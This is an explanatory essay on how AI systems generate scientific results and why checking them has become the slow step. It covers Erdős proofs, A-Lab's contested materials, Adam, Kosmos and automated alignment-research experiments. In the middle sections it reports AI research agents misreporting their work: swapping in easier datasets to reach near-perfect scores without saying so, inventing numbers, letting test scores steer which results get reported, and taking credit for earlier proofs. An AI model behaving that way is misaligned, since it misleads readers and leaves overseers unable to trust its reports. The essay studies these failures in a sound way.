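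The co-scientist's top hypothesis was that the elements use tails from different phages, which gives them access to different hosts. This matched what the team had found in the laboratory. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that the hypothesis was unique to the team and that nobody there had shared it. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

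*Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a New Scientist article, reported that the team had published a paper in 2023 about how these elements steal phage tails to spread, and that the co-scientist had received it as input. The researchers then believed an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés acknowledged that everything the system needed had already been published, but in separate pieces.

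*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents the answer as an independent match with unpublished experiments. That seems fair but incomplete. The full hypothesis was not in the literature, and it can still count as new even though it was built from published pieces, as Swanson's was. But Swanson had to work out which two literatures to connect, while the co-scientist received a well-aimed question from people who knew the answer, along with a paper that contained about half of it. It may also have succeeded partly because it overlooked the supposed limit to a single cell, which had held the researchers back.

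*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the team's own account, reports that some of the system's other four leading hypotheses led to new lines of work in the laboratory. Those hypotheses may prove to be better evidence of the system's usefulness, because nobody knew the answers when the team asked.

### Copied ideas in research proposals

A research proposal is harder to compare with earlier work than a mathematical solution is, because it can borrow its whole method from a published paper and describe it in different words. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts rated a language model's proposals as more novel than people's. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, used the same system to generate new proposals but asked 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source.

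The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals, four examples from the 2024 study and ten papers by The AI Scientist. They scored each from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the supposed source papers, who confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including cases in which these researchers could not be reached raises the share to 36%.

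Two of the four examples from the 2024 study were among the confirmed cases. One was a proposal to measure a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in an existing paper. Reviewers in the original study had not noticed the match.

The experts' instructions could have led them to see copying where there was little. In four cases, researchers who had written the source papers lowered the score by two points or more. The study also had no comparison group of human proposals, and suspicious experts would surely have found some borrowing there too. The 24% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often this system repackaged earlier work, but we can't conclude from it that people do so less often. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models have improved a great deal since then.

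The tests of plagiarism detectors are more likely to remain relevant. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise published papers as new proposals. Given a proposal and its source, a language model recognised the match about 89% of the time. When it had to find the source through an academic search engine, accuracy fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the source. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it received.

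### Results that nobody had before

AI can also produce new results. Over Christmas 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price thought that GPT-5.2 had become the first language model to solve an open Erdős problem by itself. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site found that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to another, problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Barreto has stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

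The unit distance problem was a much bigger success. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Perhaps the best early sign that the result was important is that people could build on it. Other mathematicians soon improved it, and a group that included Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

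A new theorem can still cause a dispute about credit. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results by a model called Astra, and first announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. One result improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that the model had presented this argument as its own. Another result settled a long-standing question about groups, but its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that OpenAI changed the announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

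In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) complains about missing searches and citations. Nobody in these disputes produced an earlier proof of the theorems themselves. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI credits the arguments to its system, while its staff take responsibility for their correctness. That leaves open who should trace where the ideas came from, which takes different skills from checking a proof.

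Rediscovery is much less of a worry with the most famous problems. If someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, other mathematicians would have known. But an earlier solution to an obscure problem could have gone unnoticed for decades. Most research questions, including most that an AI agent would choose for itself, are closer to the obscure problems.

### What literature searches and backtests miss

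Experts usually test whether a result is new by searching the literature, but failing to find an earlier result doesn't prove that there isn't one. Experts miss papers that use another field's vocabulary, and they may not look very hard unless they suspect copying. They also can't find results that were never published. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already found even the four apparently new solutions but considered them too minor to write up.

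Language models can now do some of the searching. Bloom, Terence Tao and others have posted notes on the site when models failed to find a solution to a problem. Bubeck and colleagues call this a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. It is useful evidence, but the conversation about Alon's proof shows that a model can miss a paper on one attempt and name it on another.

Backtesting checks whether a model can reach a result published after its training data ends. In one informal test, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a standard method for minimising a function. That version proved that a certain curve has the right shape for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the function's slope can change. The second version raised the limit to 1.75/*L*, the best possible. GPT-5 reached 1.5/*L* with a different proof. GPT-5's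 weaker result makes the test more convincing, because a model that had seen the second version would probably have given 1.75/*L*.

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, ran a larger backtest with 40 mathematical problems whose solutions appeared in 2026. Seven AI agents had up to three hours to produce a Lean proof for each problem. Without the web, they each solved between 0 and 7 of the 40. With the live web, the best agent solved 27, but this score mostly measured how well agents could find published answers. Of the 181 successes with the web, 167 came from attempts that had fetched a known solution. On Erdős problem 152, which had a public Lean proof, agents failed in all 28 attempts without live web access and succeeded in 11 of 14 with it.

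A solution published after a model's training ended may still have leaked into the model. AI systems had produced the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 solutions, and OpenAI's models accounted for 21 of those. A later model from the same company may have learned from the one that found the solution. Yao and colleagues therefore also reported scores that excluded problems solved by models from the agent's own company, along with any whose solution predated the agent's cutoff. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, solved 7 of the 40 problems without the web, and 4 of the 15 that remained after these exclusions.

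The low scores apply to particular agents with three hours and one attempt. They don't measure what AI can do at its best, since AI had solved most of these problems in the first place. The agents also tended to give up early. When the researchers kept restarting GPT-6.1-sol until its time ran out, its score without the web rose from 2 to the full 7.

The person running a backtest can leak the answer too. The physicist Alexandru Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, which he had recently worked out himself. It answered that there were none of interest. He then gave it the simpler version of the equation for empty space, which it solved, and when he asked again about the black hole, it got the right answer. Lupsasca knew that the first answer was wrong and which easier problem might help, but with an open question he might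 have believed the first answer.

Backtests also become less reliable over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 problems that Bloom selected, includes many that OpenAI's October 2026 release solved at once, and later models may train on those solutions. Similarly, an interpretability agent studying a familiar network may recall a published account of one of the network's circuits. Researchers therefore need a steady supply of recent results and a record of which models could have had access to them.

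Whether a program chooses questions worth asking is even harder to backtest. Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, had a system generate ten questions about the atmospheres of distant planets from papers published before 2021, with a person helping to select and reword them. Researchers took up all ten in some form between 2021 and 2026, and answered two. One answer overturned an earlier claim about how little water a planet's atmosphere contained. This is the study's best result, because the system had picked out a published conclusion that later proved wrong.

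The date limit applied only to the papers, though. A language model phrased the questions and rated their significance, and a recent model would have read many of the later papers in training. One question, after rewording, even asks whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope had confirmed predictions made before its launch in December 2021. The planets were also popular ones that astronomers were going to study anyway. Mao proposes comparing the ten questions with others drawn at random from the "future work" sections of review papers, to see how many of the random ones astronomers would also have taken up.

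## Why checking results became the slow step

Speeding up one part of a research project helps less than people tend to expect. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 for generating ideas and 40 for the rest, which is mostly testing. A program that generates ideas 20 times faster cuts the 60 days to 3. The project still takes 43 days, so it is only about 2.3 times faster. In general, if a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

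1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With *p* = 0.6 the answer can never exceed 2.5, even if ideas take no time at all. Testing now fills 93% of the schedule, so nearly all further savings have to come from there.

Tests also give wrong results, and these matter more when most candidates are false. Suppose 1% of 1,000 candidates are true, and a test passes 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. It passes 9 of the 10 true candidates and about 50 of the 990 false ones, so only about 15% of those that pass are true. Passing every true candidate would raise this share to only 17%. Cutting the rate of false passes from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%, and starting with candidates of which 10% are true, instead of 1%, would raise it to 67%.

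A faster generator doesn't change these percentages, but it creates more checking work. If it produces 20,000 candidates of the same quality, about 1,170 pass, and people need a slower, more reliable method to find the 180 true ones. Mathematicians can sometimes avoid this because a proof checker passes almost nothing false, but experimental scientists rarely have a test that good.

### How Adam found genes and how people confirmed them

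The robot scientist Adam started with good candidates. Its builders at Aberystwyth University set it to work on yeast's orphan enzymes. Biologists thought yeast must have these enzymes because known reactions depend on them, but they had not identified the genes that encode them.

People supplied a great deal. Adam had a logical model of yeast metabolism with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemical compounds, a general database of genes and proteins, and a freezer of yeast strains that each lacked a particular gene. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, helped to build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. Adam then worked through four steps:

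1. It used standard bioinformatics software to list yeast genes that might encode an orphan enzyme.
2. It worked out from the model which added compounds should affect a strain without that gene differently from normal yeast.
3. Its robots grew both strains with and without those compounds, and measured how cloudy each culture was at least every half hour for up to five days.
4. It compared the growth curves and decided whether they supported the hypothesis.

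Adam's software compared the two strains statistically, by testing whether it could tell them apart from how an added compound changed their growth. It then shuffled the strain labels at random many times to see how often chance alone would do as well. For one gene, the software was right 80% of the time, and fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 matched that.

Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day. In all, it made more than 6.6 million measurements, which formed 26,495 growth curves. It needed a technician to restock it and remove waste, and its builders advised keeping one nearby in case something broke.

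Adam's experiments tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and 18 passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. People then searched the literature on all 20 genes. They found strong evidence that six of the hypotheses were already known to be right, and that Adam had treated the enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. These six weren't new, but they were a useful test because the database didn't contain the answers, and the experiments had supported five of them. The search also exposed one probable mistake, a gene whose known function could explain the growth results by itself. That left 12 new results among the 18.

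Growth curves are indirect evidence, so the team also tested one enzyme chemically. Yeast uses 2-aminoadipate transaminase to make the amino acid lysine, and Adam's experiments pointed to three genes for it. People purified the proteins these genes encode, mixed them with the enzyme's starting materials and measured the product. All three proteins catalyzed the reaction. One of the three genes was already in the literature, so this check covered two of the 12 new results. The evidence for the other ten was growth curves.

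The genes had escaped notice partly because yeast has duplicate genes with overlapping functions. If one copy is missing, another makes up for much of the loss, so growth changes little. Adam could measure thousands of these small effects, a task people would find tedious. Its builders accepted that the knowledge it produced was modest, though they thought the lysine result might have solved a 50-year-old puzzle.

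Adam's hypotheses were also much more likely to be true than those in the example above, where only 1% were. At least 6 of Adam's 20 were true, or 30%, and at that rate about 89% of the positive results from the example's test would be true. The bioinformatics software had discarded most of yeast's genes before any experiment began.

Eve, Adam's successor, screened compounds for possible drugs. As King describes it, Eve relied less on competing explanations and more on repeated optimisation. It tested some compounds, learned from the results which others looked promising, and tested those. A chemist can check a hit by retesting the compound, but a compound that works in a laboratory assay still has to go through safety studies and clinical trials, which take years. Eve sped up only an early step, so by Amdahl's law the remaining steps limit how much faster the whole process can become.

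### What A-Lab made in 17 days

It took more than two years to settle, even partly, what the robotic laboratory A-Lab had made. A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, and 43 with some human help.

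The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals. The team started with compounds that the database marked as theoretical and that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable. They removed compounds that contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, appeared in two collections of known compounds, or would react with air. They chose targets from the remaining 146 based on which starting powders they could easily get.

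For each target, a model trained on about 33,000 published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, by analogy with similar compounds. Robots mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If the target made up half the sample or less, another algorithm looked for a better recipe. Only about 30% of the 353 recipes that A-Lab tried produced their target.

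A-Lab judged success from the X-ray measurements. A crystal contains layers of atoms at regular spacings, and it reflects X-rays strongly only at angles where the reflections from successive layers are in step. For layers a distance *d* apart and X-rays of wavelength λ, the main such angle θ satisfies

λ = 2*d* sin θ.

The positions and heights of the resulting peaks form a pattern that identifies the compound. A-Lab started without measured patterns for its targets, so the team simulated them from the computed structures. They trained a neural network on simulated patterns for each target and for known compounds of the same elements, with 200 slightly distorted versions of each. To identify a sample, the software ran the network 100 times with half of certain connections switched off at random and took the most frequent answer. A second program then adjusted a model of the sample, including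 the spacings and the proportion of each compound, until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. Chemists usually do this step, called Rietveld refinement, by hand.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 43 of A-Lab's claims and concluded that none of the materials was new. It found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 claims that A-Lab had counted as full successes.

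| Problem | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one too badly to be evidence | 18 |
| The structure in the analysis is not the one predicted | 8 |
| There is no evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound was already in the main database of known crystals | 3 |

The most common problem came from how databases describe crystals. A computed structure gives every atom a fixed place, but in a real sample two metals often share the same set of places at random. A-Lab's target Mg₃NiO₄ was an ordered structure, in which layers whose only metal is magnesium alternate with layers whose metal is half magnesium and half nickel. The pattern repeats every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). For X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the formula gives θ as about 10.6 degrees,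 so there should be a peak where the beam is deflected by twice that angle, or about 21.1 degrees. If the metals are mixed at random, all the layers are the same on average, so the reflections from neighbouring layers cancel and the peak disappears.

A-Lab's sample had no peak at 21.1 degrees. In random mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years, the repeat distance falls steadily from 4.214 to 4.172 ångströms as nickel replaces magnesium. The sample's repeat distance was 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way down that range, as expected for three parts magnesium to one part nickel. A-Lab had almost certainly made this known mixture. Five other samples were probably compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s, all related to the pigment Naples yellow.

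Better software would not have solved every case. One of the targets contains both tin and antimony, which have 50 and 51 electrons. Because X-rays scatter from electrons, an ordered arrangement of the two elements looks almost exactly like a random one in X-ray data, and telling them apart would require another kind of measurement. Leeman and colleagues also object to looking only for evidence that the target is present. With so many known compounds, they argue, chemists should claim a new one only after showing that the known ones explain the data less well.

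For their own analysis, they had to reconstruct the original measurements from published graphs, and they did not claim that their interpretations were final.

In January 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explained that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They took the word "novel" out of the paper's title. They had also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive, and they dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data. The corrected total is 36 of 57 targets. (It is a coincidence that this is also 36, since the table covers a different set of samples.)

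The correction largely concedes the point about novelty, acknowledging earlier experimental reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. But it also counts a target as made if the sample has the right composition and crystal structure, even when the metals are partly disordered. Leeman and colleagues would call such a sample a known compound. By this more generous definition A-Lab works fairly well, and a machine that can usually turn a predicted formula into a powder is useful. Whether the definition is fair depends on how the powder will be used, because disorder can change a material's properties.

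The same confusion has come up with MatterGen, Microsoft's program for proposing new materials. Microsoft demonstrated it with a tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr₂O₆, which chemists then made in a disordered form. Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that this was a known compound from the program's training data.

### Papers that agents write about their own experiments

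A-Lab produced real powders, even if it was unclear what they were. When an agent writes a paper about a computer experiment, a reader can't even be sure that the experiment happened as described.

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, was the first widely known system to carry a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked it for ways to reduce the energy used by a recommender system, a program that suggests films or products. An undergraduate wrote the starting code, using a standard set of film ratings, and the researchers supplied two example ideas. The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, added ten of its own.

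The system labelled all 12 ideas novel, including the two examples, which the researchers knew were not novel. Five of the 12 experiments never ran because of coding errors. The other seven each produced a paper, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system was supposed to try four values of a setting, but it used the value 2 every time. It also failed to rerun the method it was comparing against, and so reported an improvement that was impossible by design. Another paper presented a method as energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although the method used more memory.

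The AI Scientist also reviews papers. It recommended rejecting all seven, but its reviews missed the most serious faults. Beel and colleagues gave it ten papers written by people, five of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine and accepted one that the conference had rejected.

Producing the seven papers took $42 of language model use and about 25 hours of human work, or $6 and three and a half hours per paper. Beel and colleagues compared the result to the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline. They tested one topic with one dataset and a model from May 2024, so the error rates are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The low price is a more lasting finding. If a paper costs $6 to generate and an expert needs an afternoon to find its errors, most of the expense is in checking it.

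Some faults are harder to find than a missing figure or an invented number. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests two systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, for four such faults. To rule out remembered answers, it uses an invented task in which the program has to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

Luo and colleagues deliberately flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set, so an honest method could score at most about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had replaced the dataset with a smaller or artificial one, rather than looking at the answers, and some of the finished papers did not mention this. A reader of those papers would have no reason to suspect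 anything, because the method looks sound and the score excellent. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs.

Another experiment examined selective reporting. Both systems run several versions of a project and choose one to develop or report. Researchers are supposed to make this choice based on training and validation results and use the test data only once, at the end, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. For example, if 20 methods guess randomly on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best will typically score about 53%, and a paper that reports only that method will seem to show a small effect.

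Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only their test scores, so that the project with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. If the systems ignored the test data, as they should, their choices would not change.

| System | Best project chosen, before → after | Worst project chosen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
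| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% → 43.5% | 1% → 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% → 31.5% | 0% → 49% |

The choices changed a lot, especially for The AI Scientist v2, but Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked the more flattering of two measures. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the instructions listed first. When it had to pick four datasets out of 20, it took the first four on the list about 80% of the time. These choices were careless rather than dishonest, but they can still mislead a reader.

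### Which kinds of statement turn out wrong

The accuracy of an AI-written report also depends on the kind of statement. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad objective and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked outside scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

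| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The figure for interpretations seems to come from only 19 statements, 11 of them accurate, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The order of the figures is still unsurprising, because an analysis can be rerun and a citation looked up, but an interpretation has to be right about what the results mean.

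One of Kosmos's successes contains an example of this. The system received measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and correctly identified the process that a human team had found, in which cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy. But it also ruled out the possibility that the cells were making these building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues themselves point out that the data could not support this conclusion, because the measurements showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast it was being made.

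Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did about six months of their work. An average run includes 166 data analyses. If a scientist needed half an hour to check each one (a guess, and probably a low one), checking them all would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks, while the run itself took half a day. Scientists will presumably check only the analyses that matter most to the conclusion, but they would still have to read the interpretations carefully, which are the statements most likely to be wrong.

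### Auditing with logs, code and other models

Researchers have also tried to automate the checking. Luo and colleagues built an auditor from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave it 200 projects for each of their four faults. Half the projects contained the fault, sometimes because the researchers had planted it. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) reports figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from a later version of the study.

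Even the better auditor would raise many false alarms. In the 2025 version, it caught 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be correct. A stronger model would probably do better, but it still couldn't check what a paper leaves out, so Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research.

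People seldom write down every analysis they tried and abandoned, but AI research agents can record all of theirs with almost no extra work.

Several audits from 2026 used this kind of evidence. *ScientistOne* (2026) examined 15 papers from each of five systems, including its own, and reran the code behind 12 of each 15. The main score came out the same for all 12 papers by its own system, but for only 5 of the 12 by The AI Scientist v2. Not all seven failures were due to invented scores. In two of them, the program used its tuned settings only if a particular variable was set on the computer, and the auditors had set it differently. One paper by another system described a cost as a score where higher was better, which made the worst result look like the best.

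*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) traced individual claims back to their evidence. Its automated audit, which had a fixed budget, could not verify 42% to 59% of the claims by competing systems, compared with 7% for the team's own system. GPT-6 Astra then searched the web for more evidence on the competitors' 172 unverified claims. It took this second, more expensive search to find support for 113 of them, about two thirds. Another 34 went beyond or misstated their evidence, and 25 stayed unresolved. People who reviewed 20 of the automated verdicts kept 14.

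Both audits favour the system whose builders ran them, so their rankings deserve some suspicion. Tests by people without a competing product are less flattering to the field as a whole. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* reports failed or flawed output in 34% of 231 runs on SciIntegrity-Bench. That benchmark deliberately puts agents in situations where honest work conflicts with finishing the task, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often ordinary projects go wrong.

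Automated peer review is a weak check when the reviewer sees only the manuscript. The same paper describes an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that another AI had fabricated. *MLReplicate* (2026) compared six research systems, first by automated review and then by human experts. The AI Scientist v2 had no papers accepted at the first stage, which the organisers attributed mainly to the quality of its writing. Poor writing may be a fair reason to reject a paper, but it doesn't show whether the experiments were sound. The builders of another system, FARS, recruited human experts to review its papers because they thought automated measures were not enough. *FARS* (2026) explains that current AI reviewers are not designed to notice invented citations, unverifiable results or methods that differ from the code. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one would hope,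 because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

Automated checkers can also report errors in sound work. At ICML, a large machine-learning conference, a 2026 project used AI to reproduce published results, which led several authors to correct their papers. But *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that the organisers had to withdraw one accusation after noticing that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. At another conference, MLSys, the checking agent sent its questions to the authors, who either fixed the problem or explained why there wasn't one. This seems sensible, though it takes up the authors' time as well.

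Many results published by human researchers could not be reproduced when others tried. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. A team that asked the authors for data and code from 204 papers in the journal *Science* could reproduce the results of only 26%. AI-written papers with hidden faults therefore add to a literature that already has many, and the system for catching them was overloaded before agents arrived. In early measurements, the use of generative AI is associated with 36% to 60% more preprints per researcher or group, and nobody has found a way to increase the number of careful reviewers to match.

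### Where scientists' time goes now

Many people in the field now think checking results is the main constraint. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that once agents can easily write thousands of draft papers, trust becomes the bottleneck. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) organises its survey of AI scientists around what it calls the verification gap. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. These are informed opinions, and there are fewer measurements of the problem.

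The most direct evidence is *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing.

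Saving seven hours is substantial, but someone who does 45 hours' work in 38 is only about 1.2 times faster. The backlog figures are consistent with hypotheses now arriving faster than people can test them, but they don't prove it. Scientists were describing their own impressions, a quarter of the respondents had the opposite experience, and a backlog can also grow because a laboratory loses staff. Measuring how long hypotheses wait for a test, before and after a laboratory starts using AI, would give more convincing evidence.

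AI companies run their experiments on computers, so they don't have to grow yeast or bake powders. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's progress in AI. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at its usual rate.

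The 88% is a share of changes, not hours, so someone who typed one sentence of instructions counts the same as someone who spent a day finding a bug. Steering also includes deciding what to build as well as checking it. Still, the figure suggests why automatically writing a lot of code might speed up the work only a little. If the 12% of changes that needed nobody took no time, and the others took as long as before, the work would go only 1.14 times faster. Most of the others surely take less time now, so the real gain in coding should be larger, but its size depends on how long people spend on each change. The company's view may also be shifting. In an interview that The News International reported on at the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

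## Experiments in which AI agents do alignment research

People spend much less time checking results when a program can score each one. In 2026 Anthropic ran two studies in which AI agents did alignment research on tasks of this kind, which researchers call outcome-gradable. The agents devised and tested training methods and scored better than experienced researchers in both studies, although neither comparison was on equal terms.

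### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first study used a small-scale version of a problem people may face when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stands in for the people and a strong model for the advanced system. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies to the same message and picks the better one. The weak model often picks wrongly. The strong model learns from the weak model's choices and ideally ends up picking the better reply more often than the weak one does.

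Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model).

Each term is an accuracy on test data. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model.

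Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated workspace, the code for the researchers' methods and access to a server that scored its predictions. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. Within five more days they reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example, these scores would put the strong model at 64.6% with the researchers' methods and 79.4% with the agents'.

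However, the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112. The people were also tuning published methods, whereas the agents could invent their own. The study is good evidence that agents can make fast, cheap progress on this problem, but people with the same hours and freedom might also have got well past 0.23.

One of the simpler methods the agents found scored 0.68. It works like this:

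1. The weak model labels every training example, and the program records how confident it was about each label.
2. The program picks out the half of the examples with the most confident labels.
3. The strong model trains on this half, going through it twice.
4. The same strong model then trains on all the examples, going through them three times but changing its weights in smaller steps.

The idea is that confident labels are more often right, so the strong model learns the main pattern from them before it trains on the doubtful ones. One of the researchers' own methods trained only on confident labels. The agents' main addition was to train on the rest afterwards.

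Some of the higher-scoring methods were much more elaborate. One that reached 0.93 trained 16 versions of the strong model and combined their predictions. Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods, and doing so and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports the claim by Leike, one of the study's authors, that evaluating research is easier than generating it, at least when the research can be scored automatically.

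### Results on new tasks and a production model

The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep the best result. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. For a stricter test, they applied two of the methods to two other tasks, which were to judge whether computer programs and answers to mathematics problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the methods' settings but not to add or remove steps.

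Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Even the lower score was about twice what the researchers' methods had achieved. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's abilities before training, and the strong model was much weaker at judging code.

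Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of getting the model's initial opinions, which the method needs to correct bad labels, was too crude. They also point out that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

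The method that failed in the production test had scored 0.78, according to the technical account, and was not the one that reached 0.97. However, Anthropic's announcement called it the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had shown no significant effect. Since the 0.97 method was not the one that failed, the production test is weak evidence against it, but there is also no evidence yet that it works on a production model.

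### Reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour

The second study, from August 2026, was closer to the everyday work of making a model safer. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each, they picked a small model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that clearly showed the failure.

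Four agents first surveyed the literature on the failure. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing methods. Before each experiment, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and an AI monitor checked the code against the paper and the rules. Training the model with that method was then limited to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

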